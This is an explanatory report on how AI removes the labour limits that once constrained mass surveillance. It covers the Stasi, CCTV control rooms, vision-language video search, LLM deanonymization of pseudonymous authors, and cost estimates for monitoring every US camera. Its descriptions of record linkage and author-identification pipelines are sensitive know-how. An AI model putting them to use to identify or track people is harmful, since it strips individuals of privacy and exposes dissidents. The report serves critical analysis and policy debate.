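# Mass AI surveillance of citizens: the vanishing limits on watching everyone, and the safeguards proposed

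## What is mass surveillance, and what used to limit it?

Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of information about a whole population, or a large part of it, without individual suspicion. For example, a government might keep records of millions of people's phone calls, as the US National Security Agency once did, or log every car that passes its cameras. Targeted surveillance means watching a particular person or group for a stated reason, usually with a court's permission, as when detectives tap a suspected smuggler's phone under a warrant. The same equipment often serves both purposes. A street camera records everyone who walks by, and an officer may later search the footage for one robber.

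What a government can learn from surveillance depends on its ability to record events, store the recordings and analyse them. Recording became cheap, and then storage did, but for most of the history of electronic surveillance a person still had to look, listen or read, often for about as long as the recording lasted. The number of cameras was therefore a poor measure of how closely anyone was watching, though public debate tends to treat it as one because it doesn't separate recording and storage from analysis.

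Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), illustrated the point with a 1980s convenience store. Its big, expensive camera was wired to a video recorder in the back room. Cameras have since become cheaper, sharper and far more common, but little changed for shoppers, because nobody was likely to look at the recordings unless something dramatic happened. By 2014 the United States had roughly 40 million surveillance cameras, about one for every eight people, and nobody ever watched the vast majority of the footage they stored.

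The shortage of people to watch the footage made mass recording work, in practice, much like targeted surveillance, though no legislature planned this. Staff went back to the footage when they had a reason to, such as a theft or a complaint, and left the rest alone.

### The Stasi

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is the usual example of a state that watched everybody. The historian Jens Gieseke, in a reader on the secret police from Germany's federal archive, the Bundesarchiv, counts about 91,000 full-time employees on 31 October 1989. That was one for every 180 inhabitants, compared with one for almost 600 for the Soviet KGB. *Citizen Spies* (2008), a report by the German broadcaster DW on research by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, gives a figure of a further 189,000 informants in 1989, in a country of 16 million. Employees and informants together made up about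 one person in 57.

Historians' details suggest that the Stasi's surveillance was less than total, although the BStU, the agency that kept its files after 1990, has written that these numbers put all of East German society under "total surveillance". Many of the 91,000 employees were not watching particular people but checking passports at the border or working as shop assistants in the Politburo's housing estate. The ministry had grown from about 16,000 people in 1956, fastest between 1968 and 1982, but it could hardly grow after 1983 because the state was running out of money.

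Arno Polzin's chapter in the Bundesarchiv reader shows how a shortage of staff limited the Stasi's surveillance of mail. The Stasi had a little over 500 people doing this work in Berlin and about three times as many in the districts. They worked in rooms inside post offices that ordinary postal staff could not enter. They steamed letters open by machine, read them, glued them shut and tried to return them to the mail within twelve hours. A thesis written inside the ministry claimed that one evaluator got through some 800 letters a day. That leaves 36 seconds per letter in an eight-hour shift, including handwritten ones, and Polzin doubts that anyone kept this up. The Leipzig office had machines that could process up to 1,000 letters a shift, but Polzin warns against multiplying that figure across the country, because the Stasi did not have enough people to run the machines and read the letters.

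Telephone calls were even harder to monitor than letters. In the late 1980s the Stasi could have listened to at most 4,000 domestic calls at once, and it had far too few staff to evaluate what it heard. A former lieutenant colonel, whose recollections Techdirt (2013) relayed, said his department could tap 40 phones at a time. The Stasi could check any mail, whatever the address, for certain outward features or kinds of handwriting, but each phone tap had to target a particular person or number. It therefore practised mass surveillance of letters and mostly targeted surveillance of calls, most likely because monitoring calls took more labour.

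The law did very little to limit surveillance in East Germany. The constitution and criminal code set fairly strict conditions for interfering with post and telephones, and Polzin judges that the mass checks were generally illegal, but the officers followed ministerial orders and believed they were in the right.

Storage didn't hold the ministry back much either. Its surviving records fill most of an archive that holds more than 518,000 linear feet (about 158 kilometres) of files and audiovisual media, according to Jedlitschka (2012) in *The Lives of Others*. The ministry lacked people, especially people who could find out what others really thought, so it used informants. In a country that punished open disagreement, Bernd Florath writes in the same Bundesarchiv volume, finding this out meant having someone at the pub table and the family party.

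This scarcity did not protect the people the Stasi had targeted. It spared most others close scrutiny, though they could not know that. East Germans took a click on the phone line or a late letter as proof that they were being monitored, often wrongly, and some sent ironic greetings to whoever might be reading.

### The control room

Security cameras in democracies ran into the same shortage, and researchers there tried to measure it. The best-known figure, which Stanley attributes to Justice Department experts, is that after only 20 minutes of watching monitors, most people's attention has sunk "well below acceptable levels". It comes from a 1999 guide to school security that Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, wrote for the Justice Department. Green was recalling experiments Sandia had run about twenty years earlier, and the guide gives no data from them.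 A draft second edition from 2005, *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools*, gives 30 to 60 minutes instead and cites studies from 1961, 1964 and 1973. According to the draft, people did very badly after that long even when they knew what event to look for.

The well-known 20-minute figure is therefore less certain than it sounds, but this hardly matters for the argument because a guard's shift lasts many times longer than either figure.

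Operators also have to divide their attention among screens. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012) reviewed about 40 publications on closed-circuit television, and most of those that named a limit put it at 16 live pictures per operator. One set of field experiments found a limit of nine for pictures with a lot of movement. With more than 100 cameras per operator, the chance of noticing an incident falls substantially. One control room in the review had 1,100 camera views for three operators, or two at night. They glanced at a view and switched to the next. When they spotted an incident, they called the police and moved on to other cameras before officers arrived, because those cameras had already gone unattended for too long.

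At 16 pictures each, that room needed 69 people on duty, not three, and the 40 million American cameras would have needed 2.5 million at any given moment. Schreibers and colleagues found the research thin and the design guidance disappointing, so 16 is best taken as a rule of thumb, but no plausible correction would close the gap. *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), a field study of 13 control rooms with interviews of 38 operators, found that poorly configured technology also contributed to failures.

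Green advised schools to give up live watching in most cases. Cameras were worth the money for reviewing incidents afterwards, such as when a principal wanted to know who had started a fight in the hallway.

### Practical obscurity

Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection people have when information about them exists but is too difficult to find, combine or examine. The phrase comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of Press* (1989), a case about "rap sheets", the FBI's summaries of a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI compiles them on millions of people from information sent by local, state and federal agencies, according to the case summary in FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee*.

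A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the records of several brothers named Medico under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. The FBI refused, and they sued in 1979. According to the committee, the FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but withheld the rap sheet of the last one living, Charles Medico. On 22 March 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the FBI. The Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the ruling a "strikingly broad victory for the Government".

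The case was difficult because much of the information was already public. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* points out that a reporter could have learned of arrests by asking at local courthouses. But that would have meant going from one courthouse to another, whereas a rap sheet puts the records in one place. The Court held that a person has a privacy interest in keeping such scattered details from being compiled and released. On this view, facts that are harmless individually can become invasive when combined.

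The decision has an obvious gap as a limit on surveillance, because it settled only what the FBI had to give to outsiders. Charles Medico kept his obscurity from reporters but had none from the government. The FBI already held the compilation, and nothing in the ruling stopped it from compiling more.

### Two early arguments that AI would remove the limit

Stanley carried the idea over to video. Footage of any one person was scattered among cameras with different owners, and only "concentrated human time and effort" could bring it together, so people's movements remained practically obscure even as the number of cameras grew. The 2019 report argued that this was about to end because advances in computer vision would make analysing video, which was still expensive, as cheap as gathering it. No agency would hire enough guards to monitor everything, but it could run software that costs little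 and does not get bored. Systems that had stored footage in case someone needed it would start to assess everyone in view, often in real time.

Stanley compared the change to water freezing. Cooling water from 40 to 35 degrees Fahrenheit only makes it colder, but cooling it another five degrees turns it to ice. The report accepted that some uses of video analytics would do good, such as spotting swimmers in trouble in a pool, but urged lawmakers to prohibit using it for mass surveillance.

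In 2019 much of this was a forecast, as Stanley acknowledged. He drew on scores of computer-vision papers and did not claim to know which of the capabilities they described would prove successful. Software still struggled to match a pedestrian from one camera to the next when the light or the person's pose changed, a task a human guard finds easy. A single minute of low-resolution video contains about half a billion pixels, and researchers were short of labelled video to train systems.

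The argument also depends on the police having access to cameras that belong to thousands of separate shops and landlords. Software that analyzes footage cheaply does not provide that access by itself, so somebody has to connect the cameras. Stanley noted that this was happening too. Chicago had a network of nearly 20,000 cameras, and a number of other cities were working to connect private cameras to police systems.

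Four years later, in December 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, made the corresponding argument about speech and writing. It rests on a distinction between two things a private detective might do. Hired to put you under surveillance, the detective reports where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought. Hired to spy on you, the detective bugs your home and reports what you said. (Ordinary usage, like the definition of mass surveillance given at the start, covers both.)

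Surveillance in Schneier's narrow sense had gone from "manual and individual" to "bulk and mass" well before chatbots were available. Phones log locations, credit cards log purchases, and ordinary software can search these records, including old ones, without starting from a suspect. One of Schneier's examples is a search for every pair of phones that moved toward each other, turned off, and turned back on an hour later while moving apart, which may indicate a secret meeting.

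Conversations remained hard to monitor in bulk because a person had to understand them. Spyware like that sold by the company NSO Group can get a government into a phone, but a person still had to go through the material it collected. China could censor posts that contained certain words, a method Schneier called coarse and easy to bypass. Schneier thought the decisive change was generative AI's ability to summarise. It can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page or sort millions of conversations by topic. A government could then ask who had discussed a subject in the past month and how the discussion had developed, or who was planning to attend a protest. It could work out an organisation's structure from who passes instructions to whom, and find people's confidants by looking at whom they tell secrets. The Stasi, with its 4,000 lines, could not find enough staff for this work.

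Schneier conceded that the tools of 2023 were partly primitive, missing important things and getting others wrong. He replied that humans make such mistakes too, and that software can be copied by the millions and keeps improving. This reply is stronger on cost than on error, because a flawed model that a government has copied a million times makes the same mistake about everyone, while a careless human listener affects only the files they handle. The essay also gave no measurements and no price for the analysis, so in 2023 its argument was a reasonable inference from what language models could do with meetings. Schneier thought that legislation could still prohibit mass spying, but did not expect it to, because so little had been done about earlier mass surveillance.

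## How does AI replace the human watcher?

Suppose a street camera records a woman in a red coat handing a bag to a man outside a bakery at 9:14 a.m. Two streets away, another camera records her getting into a grey van. A detective interested in the bag would once have had to watch both recordings. A modern system does that work in stages, most of which it completes before anyone asks about the footage.

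### From footage to an answer

The software first detects the people and vehicles in each frame of the video and draws a box around each one. It then works out which boxes in successive frames contain the same person, and joins them into a track. Each track becomes a short clip that begins when the person enters the picture and ends when they leave it, so the hours when the street was empty are left out.

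The system then has to match the woman at the bakery with the woman at the van, which researchers call re-identification. *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics* (Munsif, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten years of research on it. Software can use the geometry of the views if two cameras cover the same spot, but otherwise it has to rely on things like clothing and build. Obstacles, odd angles and changes of light still cause mistakes. A match doesn't reveal who the woman is. To identify her, the system needs something like the van's license plate or one-to-many face recognition, which compares one face with a database of many.

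To make the clips searchable, an AI model called an encoder turns each one into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Developers train the encoder on pictures paired with text, so that a picture and a sentence describing it get similar vectors. The vector for the woman's clip ends up close to the one for "woman in a red coat" and far from the one for "empty car park". A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The system stores each vector with the camera's number and the time.

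When the detective types a sentence, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system fetches the clips with the nearest vectors. This is fast because the computer compares lists of numbers instead of going back through the video. Finally, a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images or video together with text, examines those few clips and writes an answer.

In *ForeSea*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chain like this at the chip company Qualcomm, mostly from existing parts. Users can attach a photo and ask when "this person" entered the building. The system took 2.6 seconds per question, including half a second for the search. It correctly answered 66.0% of 1,041 multiple-choice questions about surveillance videos. It was much worse at identifying when something happened. On average, the overlap between its time span and the correct one was only 13.6% of the total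 time the two covered. When the team replaced the video with the human-written captions it had used to make the questions, accuracy rose to 83.2%, so a good part of the error probably came from reading the images. The videos averaged about six minutes. A city's archive would be a harder test, because the system passes only three clips to the model and thousands would show someone in a red coat.

### Preset searches and open questions

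Older video analytics software could also detect and track people, but in a 2025 article for the ACLU, Stanley wrote that it could recognize only a narrow set of objects that developers had laboriously trained it on, and often did so poorly. To find anything else, a customer had to wait for someone to build a new detector, whereas a customer using a vision-language model can just type a new question.

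In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tried this in its simplest form. They took 950 crime videos, almost 34 hours in all, and asked four models plain questions about one frame per second, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" The software saved the frames with the most confident "yes" answers for a police officer to judge. The team did not itself train the models to detect fighting, arson or shoplifting.

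The most selective model processed the footage in about 15% of its playing time, not counting the officer's time. But on 5,909 frames that the team had checked by hand, it flagged only a quarter of the relevant ones. The most sensitive model flagged 95% of the relevant frames but also 82% of the irrelevant ones, so an officer would still have to watch nearly everything. All four models are small and were first released between 2023 and early 2025, so these figures probably understate what a well-funded agency could do now. The method is also limited because a single frame can show a punch but not a car circling the block three times, which requires tracking as well.

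Companies already sell ordinary customers tools that search video from a written description. Hikvision (2025), the Chinese camera maker, announced a video recorder with text search that June. Flock Safety, an American company best known for license plate readers, gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as a sample search on its product page, *Flock FreeForm*. The ACLU noted another of the company's examples, "landscaping trailer with a ladder", and assumed that police could also describe passengers and bystanders. 404 Media's *How cops use Flock to track people not cars* reports that police do search for people, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras at once, and that some searches mention a person's race or signs of their political affiliation.

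The most detailed public account of how states use these tools is a June 2026 Financial Times report, also published in The Irish Times as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). According to the report, older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while new ones accept almost any description. An intelligence officer can search for two men handing over a bag, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a vehicle with fresh paint. "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects," said a European official whose country uses the technology on its own cities. Schneier (2026) writes in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* that the interesting development is people's new ability to ask an AI questions about footage in ordinary language and get answers.

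According to the report in The Irish Times, Israel used such tools on footage from Tehran's traffic cameras to help find the time and place of the meeting on 28 February 2026 where Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, died in the opening attack of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The United States and Britain also have access to such tools. China is starting to use them, and software that retrieves footage from written prompts appears in its procurement records. Conntour, a Tel Aviv start-up that sells natural-language video search, counts Israeli intelligence and Singapore's home affairs ministry among its clients. Russia's security services responded to the killing by shutting down parts of the camera system that protects Vladimir Putin until engineers had tried to isolate it from the internet.

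Iran had hacked security cameras in Israel too, but the hacks were of limited use because Iran could not process the continuous stream of images.

The report rests on interviews with nearly a dozen people, many of them unnamed. The claim that AI has cut this sort of work "from days to minutes" comes from a co-founder of Airis, a company that sells such a system. In Tehran, Israel also had human sources and other intelligence, so outsiders can't tell how much the video search contributed. The report also describes a failed search for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar. Israel and its allies spent vast resources on it, including software that searched crowds for his long stride, but soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone had filmed him earlier, but he was wearing goggles and a tightly wound scarf and was not recognised. His example shows how a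 fugitive can avoid the cameras, but few people go to such lengths in daily life.

### Speech and text

A recorded phone call can go through a similar chain. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and other software separates the speakers. A language model can then translate the conversation, summarize it in two lines, label its topics and classify the speakers' attitudes, such as whether they support a strike. An encoder can turn the text into vectors, as it does with images, so an analyst can search a million calls by meaning.

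A keyword filter set to catch "protest" misses two friends who agree to "take a walk past the ministry on Friday, like everyone else". A language model that also has the date of the demonstration may infer that they plan to attend. It may also infer this about two people who are only going for a walk. If the speech recognition gets a word wrong on a bad line, the error will carry over into the translation, the summary and the label.

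Sorting text by attitude used to require a classifier that specialists had trained on many labelled examples. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed only a few examples to become accurate enough for many practical tasks. The paper also cites reports that Iranian agencies have used language-processing tools to estimate public attitudes, and that a US military system has included a language model that searches and summarises intelligence reports.

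In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. Their operators had used ChatGPT to translate protest announcements and to debug a tool for spotting human rights demonstrations on social media. In the second task, ChatGPT helped build the monitoring tool but did not do the monitoring. A government with its own language model can use it both to build such tools and to do the monitoring.

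### Record linkage

Clips and transcripts reveal much more when somebody connects them to other records. Record linkage, which means working out which entries in different databases are about the same person, is easiest when the entries share an identifier such as a phone number or an email address. *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) gives the example of people who connect a TikTok account to a shop for a discount, or use X to log in to a delivery service just once. That can be enough to tie an anonymous account to a real name and perhaps a home address. US agencies can legally buy such data in bulk from sellers that include data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal data.

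When records share no identifier, a combination of ordinary facts can often identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites two older results. Zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population, and four points in time and space single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

Once data singles someone out, naming them takes one more step. If a phone spends its nights at one address and its weekdays at one school, probably only one person fits, and a list of the school's staff with their home addresses gives the name. If the phone was in a pharmacy at the minute someone used a certain card there, and later in a café when the same card was used again, the system adds the card's other purchases to the profile. The profile then narrows down which social media accounts could belong to the same person.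 According to The Irish Times, when video is added, these systems can quickly build a dossier that covers months of someone's activities and the habits of the people they meet.

Mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a profile depends on four links, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, nearly one profile in five contains at least one wrong link. A wrong link would put somebody else's purchases or posts under the person's name.

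### Naming anonymous authors

Online posts were long the hardest records to link, because free text has no columns for a computer to compare. A skilled investigator could often work out who was behind an account, but this took hours, so it was rarely worth doing. Lermen and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, tested whether language models could identify account holders instead.

In the team's main method, a model condenses a user's posts into a profile of details such as job, city and hobbies. The software turns the profile into a vector and fetches the most similar candidates. A stronger model then compares the best candidates with the profile in detail, and the system guesses only if its confidence is high enough. For some tests, the researchers used an AI agent that searched the open web. They measured recall, the share of findable people the system correctly identified, and precision,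 the share of its guesses that were right.

| People to identify | Searched among | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News | the open web | 67% | 90% |
| 33 scientists in partly redacted interviews | the open web | 27% | 82% |
| 987 people with LinkedIn profiles | about 89,000 Hacker News accounts | 45.1% | 99% |
| 5,000 Reddit users, from their earlier posts | 10,000 sets of later posts | about a third | 99% |
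| 9,781 Reddit users, from their film reviews alone | 9,781 sets of film reviews | 2.8% | 99% |

The agent cost between $1 and $4 per person. In the first test it named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly. In the LinkedIn test, an older technique that had once matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews found 0.1% of the people at the same precision. The researchers concluded that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. The models used clues that a good investigator would also have noticed, so the main change was the lower cost.

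The high figures come from people who were not really hiding. The Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their own pages, and the researchers removed the names and links before the test. The team acknowledged that such people are easier to identify than most. In the film reviews, the system identified a larger share of the users who had revealed more. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

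A government would often face another difficulty, which is that most of the accounts it checks would belong to nobody on its list. Lermen and colleagues worked out how this affects precision:

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a true match on the list. Of those accounts, the system matches a share T correctly and a share F to the wrong person. Of the accounts with no true match, it wrongly matches a share N to somebody. The team estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, the system would find 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

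This estimate is shaky because it requires N to be about one in a million or lower, and the team tested only about 5,000 users without a match. If N were actually one in 5,000, which a test of that size could easily miss, precision would fall to about 4%, meaning about 24 of every 25 people named would be the wrong ones. The experiments are good evidence that models can identify many people who have a match in the data, but much weaker evidence that a government could pick out a few wanted people from a whole population.

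In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) set a narrower task with more than 12,000 scientific papers. A model was given only a paper's title and abstract and had to choose the author from five researchers. It ranked the right one first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 human researchers who judged five papers each. The comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the humans did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. When the five candidates worked on very similar subjects, the model's shortlist averaged 2.78 names and contained the author 51% of the time. That is no better than choosing the same number of names at random, so the model was probably mostly recognising people's subjects.

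AI may also be able to identify writers by their style. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 125 words from an unpublished draft, and it named her as the likeliest author. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. The columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), found that 124 words of one passage were enough to identify her, but other passages took more than 1,000. Stevens's *Claude knows who you are* reports the same result for a little-known blogger. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports it for the journalist Tom Chivers, but his passage came from his 2019 book, which may have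 been in the model's training data.

These are anecdotes, and they come from people with plenty of writing online under their own names. Claude could not identify friends of Piper's who had published little, though it sometimes named other members of the same circle. The reasons it gave for naming Piper were often nonsense, so an official who asked the model to justify a match might get a convincing but made-up explanation. Governments also hold writing that never appeared online, such as letters to the tax office and visa applications, so they might be able to identify people whom Claude could not.

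### What still needs people or permission

Ball argues that whether a country has all-pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". That overstates how reliable the tools are, but policy still decides a good deal, including who can get the data. Somebody has to share the footage, sell the records, order a company to hand them over or break into the system. Police who use Flock Safety's search can include other agencies' cameras only when they have authorisation and the sharing is switched on, but an administrator can remove that limit by changing a setting. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites could make bulk copying of posts harder as a partial defence.

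Somebody also has to connect the databases, because tax records, camera footage and phone locations usually sit with different bodies, in different formats and under different rules. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found that one feature enabling authoritarian practices was the centralisation of administrative data and its use for policing and political punishment. Keeping systems separate gave only partial protection, because responsibility was then spread so thinly that it was hard to hold anyone to account.

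People are also still needed to act on the results. In the test by Cavasin and colleagues, a flagged frame was only a reason for an officer to look at the footage. An officer who checks it carefully can catch the software's mistakes, but Sania and colleagues found that staff using such systems often followed the rules for human oversight so poorly that the oversight was ineffective. The number of officers still limits how many people a government can question or arrest in a day, but no longer limits how many the software can examine before officers choose whom to visit.

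## What would it cost to watch everyone?

Before software could examine footage, most of the cost of surveillance was wages. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates what the FBI would pay per hour to track one suspect by different methods. An agent of average experience cost about $50 an hour in pay and benefits. A suspect can easily spot or lose a single agent, so covert pursuit takes about five, positioned so that one can always follow. A GPS tracker takes two agents an hour to install and another hour to remove, and has a $40 monthly fee, so it costs $240 whether it runs for a day or four weeks.

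| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $50 |
| One car with two agents | $105 | $105 |
| Five cars, covert | $275 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

Following someone covertly with five cars for 28 days cost 770 times as much as using a GPS tracker. The FBI had about 3,000 trackers in use when a 2012 Supreme Court ruling made it get warrants for them or turn them off. Following that many people covertly without trackers would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the bureau had.

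Bankston and Soltani proposed a legal test based on these costs. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less, it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and constitutional limits on searches should apply. GPS tracking easily crosses that line, but the beeper doesn't, because it made covert car pursuit only about 2.5 times cheaper. Bankston and Soltani answered the objection that this would penalise the police for being efficient by saying that efficiency is welcome, but a radical jump in police power needs new legal limits to balance it.

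They called the tenfold threshold "somewhat arbitrary". It also has a loophole. They compare each technique only with the previous generation of technology, so three successive fivefold drops in cost would make surveillance 125 times cheaper without crossing the threshold.

Their figures leave out the cost of equipment and of reviewing the data afterwards. AI now does much of that reviewing.

### 100 million cameras

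In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated what it would cost to have AI look through every security camera in the United States. He assumed 100 million cameras and one frame from each every ten seconds. He counted 1,000 tokens per frame, tokens being the units in which AI models process text or images and by which companies charge for them. He put the price at $0.10 per million tokens, which he said would buy a pretty good open-source model. The multiplication goes like this:

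- 31,536,000 seconds in a year ÷ 10 = 3,153,600 frames per camera
- 3,153,600 frames × 1,000 tokens = about 3,154 million tokens per camera
- 3,154 million tokens × $0.10 per million = $315 per camera
- $315 × 100 million cameras = $31.5 billion a year

Patel rounded this to $30 billion.

Using people instead of software would cost far more. If each operator watches 16 pictures, the usual limit in the control-room research, 100 million cameras need 6.25 million operators on duty at any moment. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time operator works about 2,000 of them, so the country would need about 27 million operators, roughly one in six American workers. Paying them $15 an hour would cost about $820 billion a year, and paying them like FBI agents would cost $2.7 trillion. On Patel's assumptions, software watches the same 16 pictures for 58 cents an hour, which cuts the cost by a factor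 of at least 26, well past Bankston and Soltani's line.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The number of cameras is plausible. IHS Markit, a market research firm, counted 70 million American cameras in 2018 and forecast 85 million for 2021, according to its release in TelecomTV's *The US has a security camera penetration rate rivalling China’s*. MarketsandMarkets' *Video Surveillance Market* reports that companies shipped 15.4 million in 2024. If cameras last six or seven years, shipments at that rate would keep about 100 million in use.

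One frame every ten seconds is fairly slow. A person walks about 14 metres in that time, so someone could cross a narrow view or hand over a bag between frames. *Foresight* (2026), a paper on models that monitor live video, gives the usual rate as one check every 2 to 10 seconds, rising to one per second when a lot is happening. At one frame per second, Patel's figure would rise to $315 billion.

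His arithmetic also treats each frame separately, so it leaves out the cost of keeping track of earlier ones. *Foresight* calculates that if a model rereads the whole stream at every check, doubling the length of the video quadruples the work. The paper's method avoids this by keeping the memory at a fixed size.

Most cameras show nothing of interest most of the time. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a system that calls the vision-language model only when the scene has changed meaningfully, and reports equal or better quality at a much lower cost. The system is intended for uses such as robotics and live event summaries, so the saving on security footage is a guess. It would also vary by location, since a stockroom at night would need almost no calls and a railway station would need many.

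The number of tokens per frame could also be lower. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, a price list from late 2026, lists 258 to 1,290 tokens per image, depending on the model and the resolution. Using 258 would cut Patel's bill by about three quarters, but would probably lose some fine detail, such as a distant license plate.

Patel's biggest omission is that he counted the tokens a model reads but not those it writes, which cost more. If the model wrote a 50-token note about each frame, the notes would add about $6 billion a year with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and cheaper Google model. With the newer 3.5 Flash-Lite, they would add $39 billion, more than his whole estimate. An agency could avoid most of this cost by having the model write only when it detects something worth reporting.

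### Is a ten-cent model good enough?

Models are available at Patel's price. Google still lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at $0.10 per million input tokens. The hosting company Doubleword gives prices in *meta-models/Muse-Glimmer-30B* that imply the same figure for a Meta model that can read images and is small enough to run on consumer hardware.

It is less clear whether such a model can do the job. Gemini 4 Argon, a much stronger and far more expensive model, has cost $4 per million input tokens since the start of December 2026, and using it on every frame would cost $1.3 trillion a year. A sensible agency would run the cheap model on every frame and send perhaps one in a hundred to the expensive one, which would add about $13 billion a year.

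False alarms cost money too, because people have to check them. If the system raises a false alarm on one frame in 10,000, that is 86 million false alarms a day. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take about 130,000 full-time workers and cost $13 billion a year at an FBI agent's rate. Better models would reduce this cost, but cheaper tokens would not.

The computing power has to exist as well. *Foresight* uses the rule that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. Patel's cameras would produce 10 billion tokens per second, so a 30-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters would need 6 × 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 at best. At half that speed, the job would take about 1.2 million of them. That is consistent with a bill in the tens of billions, so companies selling tokens at a loss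 wouldn't alone explain Patel's price.

Some of the work can move into the cameras, so that the owner pays for a chip instead of tokens. Benne (2026), in *Tech Trends*, expects this shift to change the security industry as much as the move from analog to internet-connected cameras did. Cavasin and colleagues caution that current models need a lot of memory and computing power, especially on small devices.

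### Does it get ten times cheaper every year?

Patel also assumed that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. At that rate, his $30 billion figure would drop to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. By 2030, understanding what happens everywhere in the country might cost less than remodelling the White House.

A tenfold fall in price each year is at the top of the range that most of the recent evidence supports. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that overall it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same range, "very roughly", but warns that the fall might slow, because models may stop being capable below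 a certain size and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle.

The average combines very different rates. On the science test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the strongest performance fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of the weakest fell by a factor of only 1.7. Patel's plan relies on models near the bottom of the price range, whose prices may have less room to fall. If prices fell tenfold each year, the $31.5 billion cost would drop to about $3 million after four years. It would drop to $50 million if they fell fivefold each year, and only to $3.8 billion if they fell by a factor of 1.7. All of these rates come from text tests, so they are weak evidence for the price of analyzing video.

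*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly fourfold a year without adjusting for quality. But Google's cheapest line has become more expensive. Successive versions of Flash-Lite have cost $0.075, $0.10, $0.25 and $0.30 per million input tokens. The newer versions are better, so the price of a fixed level of ability may still be falling. But an agency would save money only if it stayed with a basic model, and if somebody kept offering one or the agency ran its own.

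### A low and a high estimate

The low estimate below assumes that the software skips nine frames in ten, uses few tokens per frame and gets Google's half-price rate for work that can wait. The high estimate assumes that it examines footage from every camera every second with a newer model at full price. Neither includes the cost of memory of earlier frames, human checking or connecting the cameras.

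| | Low | Patel | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames examined per camera | one every 100 seconds on average | one every 10 seconds | one per second |
| Input tokens per frame | 258 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Input price per million tokens | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Output tokens per frame | 20 | none | 50 |
| Output price per million tokens | $0.20 | none | $2.50 |
| Cost per camera per year | about $5 | $315 | about $13,400 |
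| Cost of 100 million cameras per year | about $0.5 billion | $31.5 billion | about $1.3 trillion |

The high figure is more than the $820 billion for human operators on $15 an hour, although no human can check 16 pictures every second. An agency would have little reason to pay that much, since it could save money by skipping empty frames. For comparison, Google sells live video analysis for $0.002 a minute, which is about $1,050 per camera per year, or $105 billion for the whole country, before the cost of output. Watching everything at 2026 prices therefore seems most likely to cost between a few billion and about $100 billion a year, with the lower part of that range more likely for an agency that could wait a few hours for results.

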